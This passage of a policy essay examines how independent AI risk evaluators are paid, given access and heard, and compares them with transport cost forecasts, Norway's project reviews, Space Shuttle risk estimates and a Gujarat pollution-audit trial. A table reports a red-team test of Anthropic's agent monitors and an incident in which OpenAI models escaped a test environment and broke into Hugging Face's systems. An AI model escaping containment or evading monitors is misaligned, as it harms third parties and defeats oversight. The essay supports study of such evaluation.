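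These conditions would still allow a developer to pay a fixed fee, which can create a similar incentive if the evaluator hopes to be hired again. Suppose an evaluator does four reviews a year for one developer at $500,000 each. If it thinks a harsh report has a 30% chance of losing it this client, its expected loss is $600,000 of the next year's income, more than the fee for the review. The letter's request for funding that would continue after an unflattering report partly addresses this.

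Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. An evaluator would then depend less on the company it was assessing. But if the companies jointly controlled the fund, evaluators might still hesitate to publish findings that threatened the whole industry.

Evaluators can also have reasons to exaggerate danger. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that frightening findings about new capabilities appeal to the media, company founders and social media users, which pressures evaluators to look for them. Leicht would prefer evaluators to be ordinary for-profit companies that governments and civil society hire and direct. This would separate the people who do evaluations from those who campaign to make evaluations compulsory.

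More than 100 people signed the Evaluator Forum's letter, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and many academics with no evaluation business. But the signatories also include the heads of several organisations that would probably get more work if companies followed the letter's advice. This conflict of interest is a reason to check their arguments as carefully as a developer's.

### What they may see

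Most outside evaluators send prompts to a model through an interface and study its answers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that these evaluators often have little time, limited information and limited access to the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that companies often update their systems without letting outsiders reassess the risk, and that outsiders pay comparatively little attention to how companies manage risk internally.

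An evaluator may be able to establish through an interface alone that a model can write a cyberattack. An interface is much less useful for judging whether AI has doubled the pace of a company's research, because the evidence for that is in internal test results, computing records and conversations with staff. An evaluator also can't learn through an interface whether the developer would notice if one of its own AI agents misbehaved.

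This is the main argument for embedded assessments, in which a developer gives evaluators access similar to an employee's, usually in its own offices. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe two early examples:

| | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, July and August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | One METR employee | METR and Redwood Research |
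| Time | Three weeks | Six days on site |
| Task | Attack some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents | Investigate an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
| Result or main limit | Found several unknown vulnerabilities | Could not query the model involved or directly access relevant infrastructure data |

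The investigators at OpenAI also had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Evaluators therefore need enough staff to read the evidence as well as permission to see it.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues note that he promised an ongoing arrangement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

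The promises leave much undecided. The Evaluator Forum asks for the same access as a company's senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff, except where this would expose customers' data. It also wants each company to host several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements. Charnock and colleagues recommend a continuous presence, with detailed public reports at least every three months. They would give evaluators any relevant information requested unless the company has a specific reason to refuse and states it.

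Developers have reason to hesitate before letting evaluators work in their offices. An evaluator there may come across trade secrets unrelated to the assessment, or evidence that could be used against the company in court. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, vetting them, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take off site and using cooling-off periods. These precautions would reduce the risk of leaks, but close supervision might make employees less willing to speak openly.

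Insiders are faster, too. They can test a model throughout its development and already know how the company's systems work. METR's study of research acceleration at Anthropic took 78 days, during which Anthropic and OpenAI released at least five models. A rough estimate that arrives before the decision may be more useful than a more accurate one that arrives after the next model. Permanently embedded evaluators would reduce outsiders' disadvantage because they would not have to start from nothing each time.

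Evaluators based permanently at a company may, over the years, come to share its staff's assumptions or hope to work there. Using several evaluation organisations and rotating their employees could reduce these risks, but each new evaluator would have to learn the company's systems.

### Who can redact or block a report

METR's early work shows how little control an evaluator can have. In 2023 it tested GPT-4 and Claude for their developers under nondisclosure agreements that gave it no right to share its findings with anyone else. It lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and nobody formally expected its findings to influence the decision to release the models. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR asked people not to describe this work as an audit.

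Evaluators have since gained the right to publish more, though Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in its October 2026 study. The Evaluator Forum would allow redactions only for a limited time and to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. It would also let evaluators speak to the company's board without going through management.

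These limits might not have changed much in Anthropic's case. Its stated reason, that the details could help other developers move faster, could count as protecting both intellectual property and public safety. A list of acceptable reasons makes it harder to remove a finding just because it is embarrassing, but if the developer alone decides whether a reason applies, it can interpret the list broadly.

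Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep control of the text and tell readers whether a redaction affects the conclusions. METR already had the right to tell readers this at Anthropic. Such disclosure helps readers recognise that important evidence is missing, but they still can't judge whether the evaluator interpreted that evidence correctly. An independent person with access to the full report could settle disputes about redactions, but someone would have to choose and pay that person too.

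### Whether anyone has to respond

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how often companies publicly act on outside findings. It covers reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

| Stage of the analysis | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
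| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that may be a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of these, findings without a specific and proportionate public response | 154 (86%) |

The researchers found a company response to only 25 of the 179 significant findings. They counted a response only if the company publicly described a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly credited the finding. They also found effects on public policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one of these involved binding action.

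The 86% may overstate the share of problems that companies ignored. A company may have fixed a problem privately, or announced the fix without saying who found the problem. It may have already known about the problem from its own tests, or had good reason to think the finding was wrong. If companies privately fixed half of the 154, the share of significant findings without a fix would fall to 43%. Public documents don't show whether the true share is closer to 86% or to zero.

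The figure counts only published findings, so it also leaves out problems that a developer resolves before a report appears, as Anthropic did with many of METR's objections to its 2025 pilot report. The study may therefore miss some of the cases in which outsiders had the most influence. It may also miss some of the worst cases, in which a developer ignored a finding and a nondisclosure agreement kept the evaluator from disclosing it.

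The study shows that the public usually can't tell whether a developer has acted on a finding. This makes it harder to learn whether outside estimates are any good. If a company explained why it rejected a finding, later events might show who was right, but without an explanation there is no record to compare with those events.

Charnock and colleagues would require a senior employee to answer for the company's response. The company would publish a plan listing the recommendations it will adopt, and evaluators could take unresolved concerns to the board. The Belfer Center also recommends formal procedures for responses and follow-up, modelled on the oversight of industries such as food, drugs and finance. Stephen Casper of Harvard worked on both papers and signed the Evaluator Forum's letter, so these recommendations are not fully independent.

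### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require them to hire any.

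According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management because they have much of the relevant expertise, and gives government bodies powers to check what they say. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Companies may remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. A state investigator could therefore compare the two versions later, as METR did with Anthropic's August report.

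New York's RAISE Act follows the approach of California's SB 53 and provides for an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. SB 53 also inspired Illinois's SB 315, which goes further. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Illinois law requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they have complied with it.

A compliance audit is different from an independent estimate of danger. An auditor might confirm that a developer published its framework and followed every step in it, even if the developer's tests were too weak to detect a dangerous capability. Under the Illinois law, the developer also chooses and pays the auditor.

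Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign the safety chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test models that may pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to public health, safety or society. They can skip this if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out that the code asks for "appropriate" access for evaluators without specifying what that means.

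The code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and demand access for them. Neither the choice of evaluator nor the evaluator's access would then depend on the developer's goodwill. This is the closest of these arrangements to structural separation, but it would improve estimates only if the Commission used the power and could find experts with enough technical knowledge.

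Amodei proposed stronger US rules in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The rules would make risk assessments and outside testing compulsory, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. METR's study at Anthropic would only just have fitted into that period.

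David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), which usually means that an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it. Anthropic might benefit from the plan, since it has already promised to host evaluators and the law would force its rivals to bear similar costs. Fixed costs also favour large companies. A $5 million assessment is 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $5 billion, but 10% for one that earns $50 million.

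On the other hand, the plan would let the government stop Anthropic's own training, which would be a large concession if the company only wanted an advantage. Sacks's objection is strongest if the leading companies also write the technical standards or approve the evaluators. A law could reduce that danger by giving these tasks to a public body and exempting small developers.

### Public evidence before audits

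Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. There are also no settled methods for measuring this risk. An auditor can check a company's accounts because accountants broadly agree on what the numbers mean, but evaluators have no comparable standards for a claim that the risk is "very low". Cotra therefore thinks the discussion about audits should have started with evidence, and wants outsiders to concentrate first on producing it and publishing as much of it as possible.

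She expects publication to bring three benefits. Companies could copy one another's safety methods, which they rarely share in enough detail. Scientists outside the industry could help develop standards. Others could also judge the evaluators. If an evaluator announces only its conclusion, nobody can tell whether it did careful work or was too friendly to the company.

The third benefit matters most for deciding whom to trust with an estimate. Forecasters can rarely score judgments about danger thresholds against an outcome, so others can often assess only the quality of the reasoning. Even limited publication can be useful for this. Cotra, for example, was able to make her own calculation from the unredacted part of METR's study of Anthropic.

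Cotra accepts that some secrecy is necessary. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, which she worked on, explained its methods but left out its prompts and code. Developers might also show evaluators less if they expected everything to become public. An evaluator that accepts some redactions may therefore make a better estimate than one that insists on publishing everything, though its estimate will be harder for readers to check.

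Some critics object to the whole approach. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that it puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because companies may continue until somebody shows that a model is dangerous. It points out that the UK's AI Security Institute does not regard its evaluations as comprehensive assessments of safety. If an evaluator finds nothing in three weeks, the developer can go ahead, although a longer test might have found a serious problem.

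The burden of proof can matter more than the estimator's independence. Suppose an outside evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a danger threshold. Under a rule that restricts a model only if a crossing is more likely than not, the developer can release it without stronger safeguards. Under a rule that requires the developer to show that the chance is below 5%, the same estimate would prevent that release. The second rule also gives the developer a reason to give evaluators more access, since missing evidence would count against it.

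## Forecasts by project promoters: transport schemes and the Space Shuttle

Nobody can yet check most estimates of AI danger against outcomes, but a government that builds a railway eventually learns what it cost and how many people use it. Researchers have compared hundreds of such results with the forecasts that decision makers relied on. The forecasts usually came from organisations that wanted to build, and most made building look more attractive than it was. Since 2000, Norway has tried to correct this by requiring outside consultants to review the cost estimates for its largest public projects.

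### Costs and passenger numbers

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) examined 258 transport projects in 20 countries, worth $90 billion in total. It compared each project's final construction cost with the estimate when decision makers chose to build, adjusting for inflation. For example, a bridge estimated at $200 million that cost $250 million would have an overrun of 25%.

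| Type of project | Average overrun | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Rail | 45% | 38 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34% | 62 |
| Roads | 20% | 30 |
| All | 28% | 39 |

Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of the projects. The standard deviations are large, so the average for tunnels is a poor guide to what any one tunnel will cost. The estimates did not become more accurate over the 70 years the data covered.

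*How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2005) compared forecast traffic with actual traffic for 27 rail and 183 road projects. Rail traffic was on average 51% below the forecast, or 40% below if two unusual German projects are included. Road traffic was on average 9.5% above the forecast. Half of the road forecasts were wrong by more than 20%, but they were too low about as often as too high.

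The errors in the road traffic forecasts were therefore mainly noise, while the rail forecasts were strongly biased. Because the two rail errors compound, a railway that cost 45% more than planned and carried 51% fewer passengers would cost about three times as much per passenger as its promoters had forecast.

One possible reason for the difference is how governments pay for the projects. In the United States, states receive most federal highway money through a formula, so a state's road agency gains little from a low estimate and needs an accurate one to plan its budget. Cities compete for rail grants, and a city that submits an honest estimate may lose to one that submits a flattering one. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggested this explanation for the smaller cost overruns on roads but said it needed more research. Railways could also be harder to forecast for other reasons, such as their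 technology.

Forecasters can also make the same large error when they have no obvious stake in the outcome. Danish road traffic fell after the oil crises of 1973 and 1979, and forecasters assumed the change would last. When traffic boomed in the 1980s, their average error rose from 3% to 55%. Many of the outside forecasters who underestimated AI progress also expected an earlier pace to continue.

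### Did the promoters lie?

Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued by elimination that the main cause was strategic misrepresentation, which they also called lying. If poor data and methods were to blame, estimates would be too high about as often as too low, and would improve as methods improved. Neither was true. Sincere optimism could explain why the errors went in one direction, but they thought it implausible that a whole profession would fail to learn from its mistakes for 70 years. The remaining explanation was incentives. A low estimate helps a project win approval, and the penalty for being wrong is usually small.

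Interviews support part of this argument. The planning scholar Martin Wachs interviewed people who had worked on American transit projects, and many said they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered the cost estimates and raised the passenger forecasts for an elected official who wanted a federal grant. When the railway disappointed, the official blamed the staff's forecasts. In a later study, another planner said, "You will often as a planner know the real costs", but explained that admitting them would make national funding less likely.

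These interviews show that some forecasters lied, but not how many. Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledged that they had not conclusively proved that lying was the main cause. Their case against optimism as the explanation also assumes that forecasters get useful feedback. A railway may open ten years after the forecast, when the forecaster has moved to another job, so a profession could repeat an honest mistake for a long time.

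Flyvbjerg later gave optimism a larger role in explaining forecast errors. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), he argued that optimism explains more of the error where political pressure is low and misrepresentation explains more where it is high, though both can affect the same project.

Overruns can also appear when every estimate is honest and unbiased. Suppose a government must choose between two railways that would each cost £100 million. Estimators are equally likely to put each one at £80 million or £120 million, so they are right on average. The government builds whichever looks cheaper. Three times out of four, at least one estimate is £80 million, and the chosen railway overruns by 25%. The rest of the time, both estimates are £120 million, and the railway costs 17% less than expected. The average overrun is about 15%.

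This kind of overrun comes from choosing the project with the lowest estimate, so independent estimators would not prevent it. An AI developer would create the same problem if it commissioned several honest evaluations of a model and relied on the most reassuring one.

### The critics' objections

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, reject both the methods and the conclusions of the 2002 study. They consider "error or lie" a false choice that ignores how governments procure large projects. Flyvbjerg and 13 co-authors replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018). Both sides were unusually hostile, but they raised three substantive issues.

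Whether a project looks over or under budget can depend on which estimate is compared with the final cost. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui prefer the budget at the time the builder signs the contract, which comes later and usually produces a smaller overrun. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports that costs rose by an average of 19.7% between the decision to build and the start of construction, but then came in 4.5% below the updated estimate.

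Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that the right starting point depends on the question. The contract price is suitable for judging a builder, but decision makers relied on the earlier estimate, so that estimate is better for judging whether a promoter misled the people who approved a project. For the same reason, the most important estimate for an AI model is the one the developer had when it decided to release the model.

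Projects also change after they are estimated. Los Angeles added safer crossings, better pavements and new fences to its Blue Line railway after the original estimate, so some of the extra money paid for extra benefits. The critics see such changes, and the complexity of large projects, as major causes of overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answer that planners know projects tend to grow and should allow for it. This is convincing for predictable additions such as safety work, but less so if politicians later decide to build two more stations, because the estimate for the original line may have been correct. It is impossible to tell from total costs alone which kind of addition caused an overrun.

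The critics also object that the sample of 258 projects did not represent transport projects in general and was too small, calculating that the study needed 383. Flyvbjerg and colleagues correctly reply that the necessary sample size barely depends on how many projects exist. They had acknowledged in 2002 that the sample was probably unrepresentative, but thought it understated the problem, because well-run projects keep better records and managers of badly run projects may hide theirs. Later databases of 806 and 2,062 projects gave similar results.

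A larger sample can have the same bias as a smaller one, however, and a statistically significant result does not make a sample representative. Researchers may find well-run projects easier to study, but they may also pay more attention to notorious failures. The critics cite an Australian think tank's analysis of 542 projects, in which only 34% had overruns. But that analysis excluded 56 projects with very large overruns, and an earlier study by Love himself found overruns in 95% of 58 Australian projects.

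In a second paper, *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) argue that the evidence for attributing overruns to the planning fallacy, psychologists' term for optimism bias about one's own plans, came from flawed methods. The studies on both sides of the dispute found that large transport projects cost more than expected on average, but the cause is much less certain.

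### Correcting a forecast with past cases

Reference class forecasting avoids the question of motive by starting from what happened to similar projects. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the underlying idea in 1979, after Kahneman had seen the problem on a team that was writing a school curriculum. The team's members estimated that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. When asked how long similar teams had taken, their curriculum expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the others had needed seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

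Flyvbjerg describes three steps, which the British government adopted for large transport projects in 2004:

1. Choose a set of similar past projects. For a new motorway, the British method used 172 completed road projects.
2. Find out how those projects' costs differed from their estimates. Half of the road projects had overruns of 15% or less, and 80% had overruns of 32% or less.
3. Place the new project in that distribution. If planners estimate that the motorway will cost £100 million, a budget of £115 million gives about a 50% chance of staying within it, and £132 million gives about an 80% chance.

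The planners do not have to predict whether the new motorway will encounter unstable ground, a legal challenge or bad weather. They only have to assume that such problems will occur about as often as they did before. The percentage they add is called an uplift, and it was larger for other types of project:

| Type of project | Uplift for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Uplift for an 80% chance |
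|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% |

In October 2004, the engineering firm Arup applied these figures to a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter, a council-owned company, had estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added 25% for risk and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The British figures implied a budget of £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within it and £400 million for an 80% chance. Arup thought even these budgets were probably too low, because the project was at an earlier stage than the projects used to calculate the uplifts.

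Promoters may use a smaller uplift if they can show that they manage risk better than their predecessors, but Arup found little evidence of this in Edinburgh. Nearly every promoter can name something that makes its project look safer than the others. Flyvbjerg and Budzier warn in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) that reducing the uplift can bring back the original optimism unless objective evidence supports the reduction.

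The tram project cost more than the method had predicted. Flyvbjerg and colleagues note that the planners later abandoned the method, and that one project in five can be expected to exceed a budget that has an 80% chance of being enough. Their second argument is sound, but it also means that one project finishing within budget would have been poor evidence for the method, which can only be judged over many projects.

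Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that about a dozen independent evaluations support the method's accuracy. They quote one by Batselier and Vanhoucke, which used data from real construction projects and found that the method performed best for both cost and time. This is encouraging, but Flyvbjerg helped develop the British uplifts and his co-authors use the method in their work, so they have a stake in its reputation. A list of favourable studies is not enough to support their broader claim that no other method will do better on average.

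The method should work well against honest optimism, but a dishonest promoter can get around it. A promoter who knows the government will add 32% can submit an estimate of £76 million instead of £100 million, and the final budget will still be about £100 million. A promoter can also choose a flattering set of past projects. Flyvbjerg therefore recommends review by independent bodies and penalties for repeatedly producing misleading forecasts.

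Builders may spend the reserve in a larger budget simply because it exists. The method also needs many comparable cases. Flyvbjerg concedes that these are harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies, which is a serious obstacle for AI.

### Norway's outside reviewers

Norway introduced its compulsory reviews after several scandals over public projects in the 1980s and 1990s. They originally applied to projects with an estimated cost of at least 500 million kroner, about €60 million. The government raised the limit to 750 million kroner in 2011. Investments in the oil sector and by state-owned limited companies are exempt.

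The Ministry of Finance chooses a consultant by competition to review the project and excludes any who have already worked on it. The agency that wants to build gives the consultant its full estimate and its plans for managing the project. The consultant checks them, makes a separate estimate and recommends a budget before Parliament votes. Parliament can ignore the advice. Consultants chosen this way are much more independent of the promoter than most AI evaluators are of developers, and they still get detailed information.

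The agency and the consultant each calculate two budgets, one with a 50% chance of covering the project's cost and one with an 85% chance. Parliament usually approves slightly less than the 85% figure. The agency has to aim for roughly the 50% figure and needs the ministry's permission to spend more. This makes it harder for the agency to treat the reserve as ordinary money.

*The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns* (Odeck, Welde and Volden, 2015) compared large Norwegian road projects from before and after the change, measuring each project's final cost against its approved budget.

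| | Before (18 projects) | After (22 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference from budget | +13.0% | −10.8% |
| Standard deviation | 21.5 | 17.2 |
| Projects over budget | 72% | 27% |
| Projects under budget | 22% | 68% |

Odeck and colleagues concluded that the reviews had reduced overruns but had not made the agency's estimates more accurate. The average error had changed direction and was almost as large as before, though the spread of errors had narrowed a little. Combining the average error with the spread (as a root mean square) gives a typical error of about 25% before the reviews and 20% after. The samples are too small to establish that this modest improvement is real.

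The comparison also makes the later estimates look worse than they were. A budget with an 85% chance of being enough should usually leave money over, so accurate budgets should produce an average overrun below zero. Only about 15% of projects should exceed such a budget, but 6 of the 22 did. The budgets may have been slightly too low, although six or more overruns would occur by chance about 10% of the time. If budgets before 2000 contained smaller reserves, part of the change came from adding money rather than from better forecasting.

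Odeck and colleagues also compared the consultants' own estimates with the road agency's. They expected the agency to be more accurate because it had much more experience with roads. Instead, final costs were on average 11% below the agency's estimates and only 3% below the consultants'. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

The agency seems to have started inflating its estimates to avoid the embarrassment of an overrun. If so, the reviews replaced one motivational bias with another. The new bias is less likely to get a bad project approved, but it ties up money that could pay for other projects. The bias would be hard to notice without a second estimate from someone who isn't accountable for overruns.

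The consultants worked after the agency and with its documents, so they could keep what was good in its estimate and correct the rest. Norway therefore gained much of the benefit of separate estimators while losing little information. The consultants' better performance does not mean that outsiders would do well on their own.

It is also uncertain how much of the improvement the reviews caused. Average overruns on road projects costing less than 50 million kroner, which were far too small for a review, hardly changed (10.9% before and 11.4% after). This suggests that Norwegian estimates had not improved generally. But cost performance also improved on larger projects that were not reviewed. Odeck and colleagues think the road agency applied what it had learned from the reviews to these projects too. Odeck had earlier suggested that reorganising the agency had improved its control of costs.

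A later paper, *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance* (2022), also presents the system as a success. It reports evidence that better estimation methods and outside review together improve cost control. Norway introduced both, so it is difficult to tell how much either would achieve alone.

### The Space Shuttle

Estimates for NASA's Space Shuttle differed by far more than those for any railway, although most came from people working on the same programme. In January 1986, the Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*. He wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100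 to 1 in 100,000 per flight, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

Feynman also reported several estimates of the chance that the main engines would fail catastrophically:

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
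| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The most reassuring figures came from the managers, who had to defend the programme, and from the company that made the engines. Feynman suggested that the managers may have wanted to reassure the government so that it would keep funding the Shuttle, or may have sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. He could not tell which explanation was correct. The first corresponds to strategic misrepresentation and the second to optimism bias.

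The Shuttle flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011, and NASA lost two orbiters, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003, a rate of about 1 loss in 68 flights. With so few losses, the true average risk could plausibly have been between about 1 in 560 and 1 in 19. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 is well inside this range. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. Neither loss was caused by a main engine, so the flights do not show which of the engine estimates was best.

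The engineers had an advantage in this comparison, because Feynman collected their figures after Challenger exploded. But estimates made before the accident by people outside NASA's management were also much higher than 1 in 100,000. In a 1983 review for the US Air Force, Weatherwax and Colglazier used the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets to estimate that the Shuttle's boosters would fail about once in 35 launches. A range safety officer, whose job was to protect the public from rockets that went off course, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 24.

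These estimates were, in effect, reference class forecasts. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature rocket, and special care might reduce the risk to somewhat below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that the earlier rockets had carried no people and that a vehicle with a crew had to be far more reliable. Their argument explained why NASA wanted the Shuttle to be safer, but it was not evidence that NASA had made it a thousand times safer.

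Near the end of the programme, NASA used what it had learned to estimate the risk of earlier flights. It concluded that the risk had been roughly 1 in 10 at first and had fallen to about 1 in 90 by the end. If that is right, even the engineers' estimate was about ten times too low for the Shuttle of 1986. The 1 in 10 figure may be somewhat too high, because it implies only about an 8% chance of safely completing the 24 flights that preceded the Challenger disaster.

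The engineers worked for NASA or its contractors, so they were not formally independent, and those at Marshall reported to managers who gave much lower estimates of the risk. But they knew the hardware well and had less to lose from an alarming answer than the people responsible for the programme's budget and schedule. Better estimates were therefore available inside NASA, and Feynman got them by asking the engineers directly.

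## Pollution audits and bond ratings: changing who pays the assessor

Norway's road reviews and the Shuttle estimates suggest that assessors with less at stake can be more accurate, but neither was a controlled experiment. Economists ran one with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. They changed who chose and paid the auditors at some factories, kept the existing arrangement at the others, and sent separate teams to measure the same pollution again.

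### Auditors chosen by the factories

In 1995, farmers in Gujarat sued the state for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The state's High Court responded by requiring heavily polluting plants to have an environmental audit every year, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). An auditor visits the plant three times a year, measures its air and water pollution, and reports to both the plant and the state regulator. Originally, the plant chose and paid the auditor.

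*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes several safeguards that the court included. Audit teams had to meet technical standards and renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports.

Prices suggested that the safeguards were not working. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors were probably skipping some measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely read them, but it did punish violations it found by other means. In the year before the trial, it cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants, so a plant had good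 reason to want a clean report.

### The trial

The trial covered 473 plants in Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, during 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a reformed system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for a proper audit and a small profit.
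- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants that still chose their own auditors. The legal limit for particulates (soot and dust) was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors in the usual system reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, and 7% above it. The rechecks found 19% in that band and 59% above the limit. An auditor's report that a plant was within the limit therefore had at most about a 44% chance of being true (41 ÷ 93).

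The rechecks did not bunch just below the limit, as they would have if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply. This suggests that the bunching in the auditors' reports came from false readings. Auditors also reported figures just below the limit for some plants that were much cleaner, probably because inventing a figure was cheaper than measuring a very low one. The false readings hid some of the cleanest plants as well as the dirtiest.

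The next table compares the two systems. The rows for all pollutants come from the study's regression results.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit: auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit: rechecks | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants, readings within the limit: auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All pollutants, readings within the limit: rechecks | 56% | 62% |

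The gap between the compliance rates reported by auditors and those found in rechecks fell from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some false reporting continued after the reform, since auditors still recorded too many particulate readings just below the limit.

Some of the 29 points may not have been the auditors' fault, because plants knew when an auditor was coming and could run their pollution-control equipment that day, while the rechecks were a surprise. But plants in both systems knew the audit dates, so advance notice cannot easily explain why the gap was so much smaller under the reform.

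Fifteen audit firms worked in both systems in the second year, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the reformed rules, which means the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Plants also polluted less when their audits became more truthful. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the comparison group. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group contributed to this difference, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The reduction was mainly in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network that helped run the trial, gives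 a more favorable account, in which plants cut both air and water pollutants by 28%.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator usually threatened to close plants or disconnect their utilities only if they polluted far above the limit. Plants slightly above it had little to fear from an honest report, so they had little reason to pollute less.

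### Which part of the reform worked?

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so its results don't show how much of the improvement came from separating auditors from the plants. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depended on the others to work. An auditor who receives a fixed fee from a central fund can still take a bribe if nobody rechecks the work. If plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in business even when some work is rechecked. An auditor cannot do honest work for a fee that does not cover the measurements.

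The timing of the changes provides some evidence about the effect of paying auditors for accuracy. When this pay began, the pollution that auditors reported in the reformed group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. This is large compared with the average of 0.30 standard deviations by which auditors in the usual system understated pollution. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, and more audit firms worked in the reformed group in the second year, which may have contributed to the jump.

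Auditors in the reformed group had also reported more pollution from the start of the first year, before accuracy affected their pay. The difference then shrank during that year. Duflo and colleagues think this was because the plants were polluting less. But some auditors may have become less careful once they saw that inaccurate reports had no immediate consequences.

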